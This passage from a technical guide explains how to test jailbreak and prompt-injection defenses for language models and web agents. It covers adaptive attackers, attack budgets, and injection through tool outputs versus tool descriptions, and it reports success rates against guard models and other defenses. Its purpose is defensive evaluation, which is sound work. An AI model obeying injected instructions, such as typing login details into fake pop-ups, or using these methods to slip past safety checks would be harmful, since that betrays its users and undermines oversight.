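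Someone has to check that the attacker's variants are still harmful. Suppose a tester produces 400 rewordings of harmful requests and the guard passes 60, an apparent evasion rate of 15%. Reviewers who don't know the guard's decisions then find that 100 of the 400 are no longer harmful, including 40 of the 60 that passed. The real evasion rate is 20 out of 300, or 6.7%. The other 60 harmless rewordings, which the guard flagged, are false alarms.

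Automated attackers make this problem worse because they tend to soften their goal. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, found that their attacking model would turn a request to argue for a position into a request to rebut it unless a rule explicitly forbade this. Checking programs is more mechanical, since a tester can run each altered file and see whether it still does its damage.

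### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Known attacks take little effort to run, and a detector that fails them needs no further testing. They also provide a baseline for the next step. Bayoumi and colleagues compared the two steps on defenses that leave the model unchanged. They first ran 300 fixed harmful prompts, then gave an automated attacker up to ten attempts at each of the same 300 goals. The table shows the share of goals the attacker achieved.

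| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder of safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the user's message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check of the response | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The fixed test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defense. On Llama, the reminder and the marking performed about equally well against fixed prompts, but the marking failed nearly twice as often as the reminder against the adaptive attacker.

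Most of the increase on Qwen came from making more attempts rather than learning from the responses. In a sample of 100 goals, the combined defense failed on 11 with fixed prompts, 41 when the attacker made ten attempts without seeing responses, and 48 when it could read them. Hiding the reasons for a refusal would therefore have helped little. The attacker didn't know which defense it faced, so one that did might have succeeded more often.

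The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a larger increase when people designed the attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of an agent built on a 2024 model. The testers developed attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so they could not tune an attack to the test. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

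CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each. Counting an attack as successful if any attempt worked raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80% because success rates varied by task, and some attacks rarely worked even when repeated. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. The tasks also differ in severity, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

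#### Choosing a budget

A test's budget can limit the attacker's number of attempts, computation or hours of human work. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on computation, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break isn't meaningfully more robust than one that takes one second. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attempts to stop people from training copies of a model on its outputs, recommends basing the budget on the resources real attackers have rather than on test conventions. Every test has to stop somewhere, and its result applies only to attacks within its budget.

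A tester should therefore plot the attack's success against its budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, a more patient attacker would probably do better. The budget can also affect how defenses compare. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) rates image defenses at several budgets using combinations of attacks, and for one type of pixel change, 17 defenses moved at least five places in the ranking.

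A tester who uses several attacks should score each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each get 50 of 100 harmful inputs past a detector, with no overlap between the two sets. Reporting either attack alone gives an evasion rate of 50%, but an attacker who chooses the right one for each input gets all 100 past.

#### Signs that the attack is too weak

Athalye and colleagues list results that suggest a faulty attack and not a robust defense:

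- Random changes succeed where a directed search fails.
- An attacker with no access to the model does better than one with full access.
- A search with many steps does worse than a search with one.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't raise it to 100%.

The last two signs apply to image classifiers, where an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture. They don't apply to a monotone detector under a threat model that permits only additions, because even unlimited padding should achieve nothing there, and this can be proved.

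If the developer changes the defense after seeing the attacks, the adaptive test has to start again with an attacker who knows the new defense. Otherwise, the new defense is tested only against attacks that were designed for the old one and that the developer had already seen when making the change.

### The same attack through another route

An agent reads text from several sources, and a test that uses only one of them can miss most of the risk. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models by placing the same malicious instruction either in a tool's output or in its description, the text that tells the agent what the tool does. Gemini-3-Flash followed the instruction 8.8% of the time when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs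 of models, 35 ranked in the opposite order when the instruction moved from one place to the other, so a buyer who tested only one could easily have picked the less secure model.

They also tested three defenses, using three models and a set of banking tasks. The last column shows how often the agents completed their tasks when nobody attacked.

| Defense | Attack success, tool outputs | Attack success, tool descriptions | Tasks completed |
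|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking tool outputs as data | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the available tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's prompt cut successful attacks by more than two-fifths when the attacker's instruction was in a tool output, but did not reduce them when the same instruction was in a tool description. The attack success rate in the second case rose from 51.1% to 54.6%, which is probably noise, since the percentages are consistent with about 140 attempts and the difference would then be five attacks. The tool filter blocked both routes, but by withholding tools, including ones the agents needed.

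The study covers two routes and mostly one style of attack, so testing other routes could change the results again. A tester with little time can at least find which of these two routes is less well defended by trying five attacks through both, then continue with the more successful route. This approach recovered 73% of what testers missed by using tool outputs alone.

### Misses, false alarms and usefulness

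A detector can do well on any one of these measures by doing badly on another. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) shows this for agents that use websites. The attacks were deceptive pop-ups, which succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as typing login details into a fake page. The first type of agent received screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while the second received only screenshots. The adaptive attacker had ten rounds to adjust each page to the defense. These are the attack success rates against four of the defenses.

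| Defense | Screenshots and page elements, fixed | Same agent, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed | Same agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B (guard model) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (examples in the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

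Across all the defenses, adaptive attacks succeeded 91.99% of the time against the first type of agent and 91.87% against the second. Without any defense, the fixed attacks had already succeeded 89.3% and 92.0% of the time, so most of the defenses offered little protection even before the attacker adapted. SnapGuard was the main exception, but it lost most of its protection once the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which is a proxy for malice.

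The results also depended on which fixed attacks were used. Several of these defenses had stopped almost all attacks in an older collection, whose pop-ups stated the malicious goal openly.

The false alarm figures are easy to misread without the detection figures. None of the detectors flagged anything in 60 runs on harmless pages, but three of them had not flagged any of the fixed attacks either. DeAction stopped some attacks, but it also raised alarms in 43 of the 60 harmless runs with the first type of agent and 5 of 60 with the second.

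Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell to 0% for both types of agent. However, when the same pop-ups carried legitimate notices and no malicious link, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the first type of agent and to 38.9% for the second. The retrained detector had apparently learned to recognize the pop-ups more than their malicious content. The 0% success rate also comes from the kind of pages used in retraining, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to the new version.

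For a fair comparison, all these figures must be measured at the same threshold. In the tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, the combined defense had the lowest attack success on both models, but the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Whether this increase is acceptable depends on how many such requests the system receives and how much damage an attack would do.

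### What 300 tests without a miss can show

Suppose a tester draws 300 variants independently from some source, such as a program that rewords harmful requests at random, and the detector catches all of them. If its true miss rate on variants from that source is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The largest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

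which gives p = 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n variants without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/n, so getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 variants. With one miss in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation fails if the variants aren't independent. As with held-out families, 30 rewordings of each of 10 requests may amount to little more than 10 observations, and the limit for 10 observations is 26%.

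It also applies only to variants drawn in the same way. In Sakib and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4, the malicious instruction failed in all 403 attempts through tool outputs. If those attempts are treated as independent, the attack success rate through tool outputs is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. Through tool descriptions, the same instruction succeeded in about 107 of 403 attempts, or 27%.

#### Random variants and chosen ones

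Attackers can keep trying variants until one passes. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of random rewordings. It has about a 22% chance of catching all 300 in the test, but an attacker who can check 1,000 rewordings against a copy of the detector has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that passes. The miss rate on the worst variant, M* in the earlier notation, is therefore close to 100%, even though the miss rate on random variants is 0.5%.

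Carlini and colleagues give the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A directed search might find one quickly, which is the main reason to use this kind of search. But a search that finds nothing doesn't provide a limit like the 1% above, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find an existing weakness.

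Averages can also hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabeled a few training images on which a model was likely to be unsure. After adversarial training, small changes to the images altered the model's answer on 91.1% of the mislabeled images it had learned, compared with 36.8% of ordinary images. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the changes to the mislabeled images restored the correct answer, which is probably easier than causing an error.

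A certificate covers every permitted change to a given input, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which variants the tester tried or on the attacker's skill and budget. The tester still has to estimate how many other inputs can be certified. If a tester certifies all 300 inputs in a random sample, the same calculation gives 95% confidence that less than about 1% of similar inputs lack a certificate.

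Jung and Szyller point out that refuting a certificate takes different evidence from refuting a measured miss rate. One successful attack within the stated limits disproves a certificate. A measured miss rate of 5% already allows for some failures, so a critic has to show that a stronger attack within the same threat model raises the rate.

### What a credible robustness claim must state

A study that tests only fixed attacks can't support a claim about attackers who know the defense, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes. Two success rates also aren't necessarily comparable, even if both are percentages. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens some published comparisons to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. One study may count a single attempt and another the best of many, or they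 may use different harmful requests and different judges of success.

A claim that others can check and compare should therefore state:

- **The system:** the model version, settings and threshold, and everything the detector reads.
- **The threat model:** what the attacker wants and knows, which changes are allowed, and through which routes the attack can enter.
- **The variants:** where they came from, which families the developer held out of training, and who confirmed that they were still harmful.
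- **The attacker's effort:** the number of attempts, the computation and the hours of human work, how the attacker adapted to this defense, and whether success was still rising at the end.
- **The misses:** the rates on unaltered inputs, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks, counting the best attack on each input, with sample sizes, confidence intervals and separate results for the most serious harms.
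- **The costs:** false alarms on ordinary inputs and on harmless inputs that resemble attacks, and how well the whole system still does its job, all at the same threshold.
- **The kind of evidence:** a measured rate, a search that failed or a certificate, and what result would prove the claim wrong.
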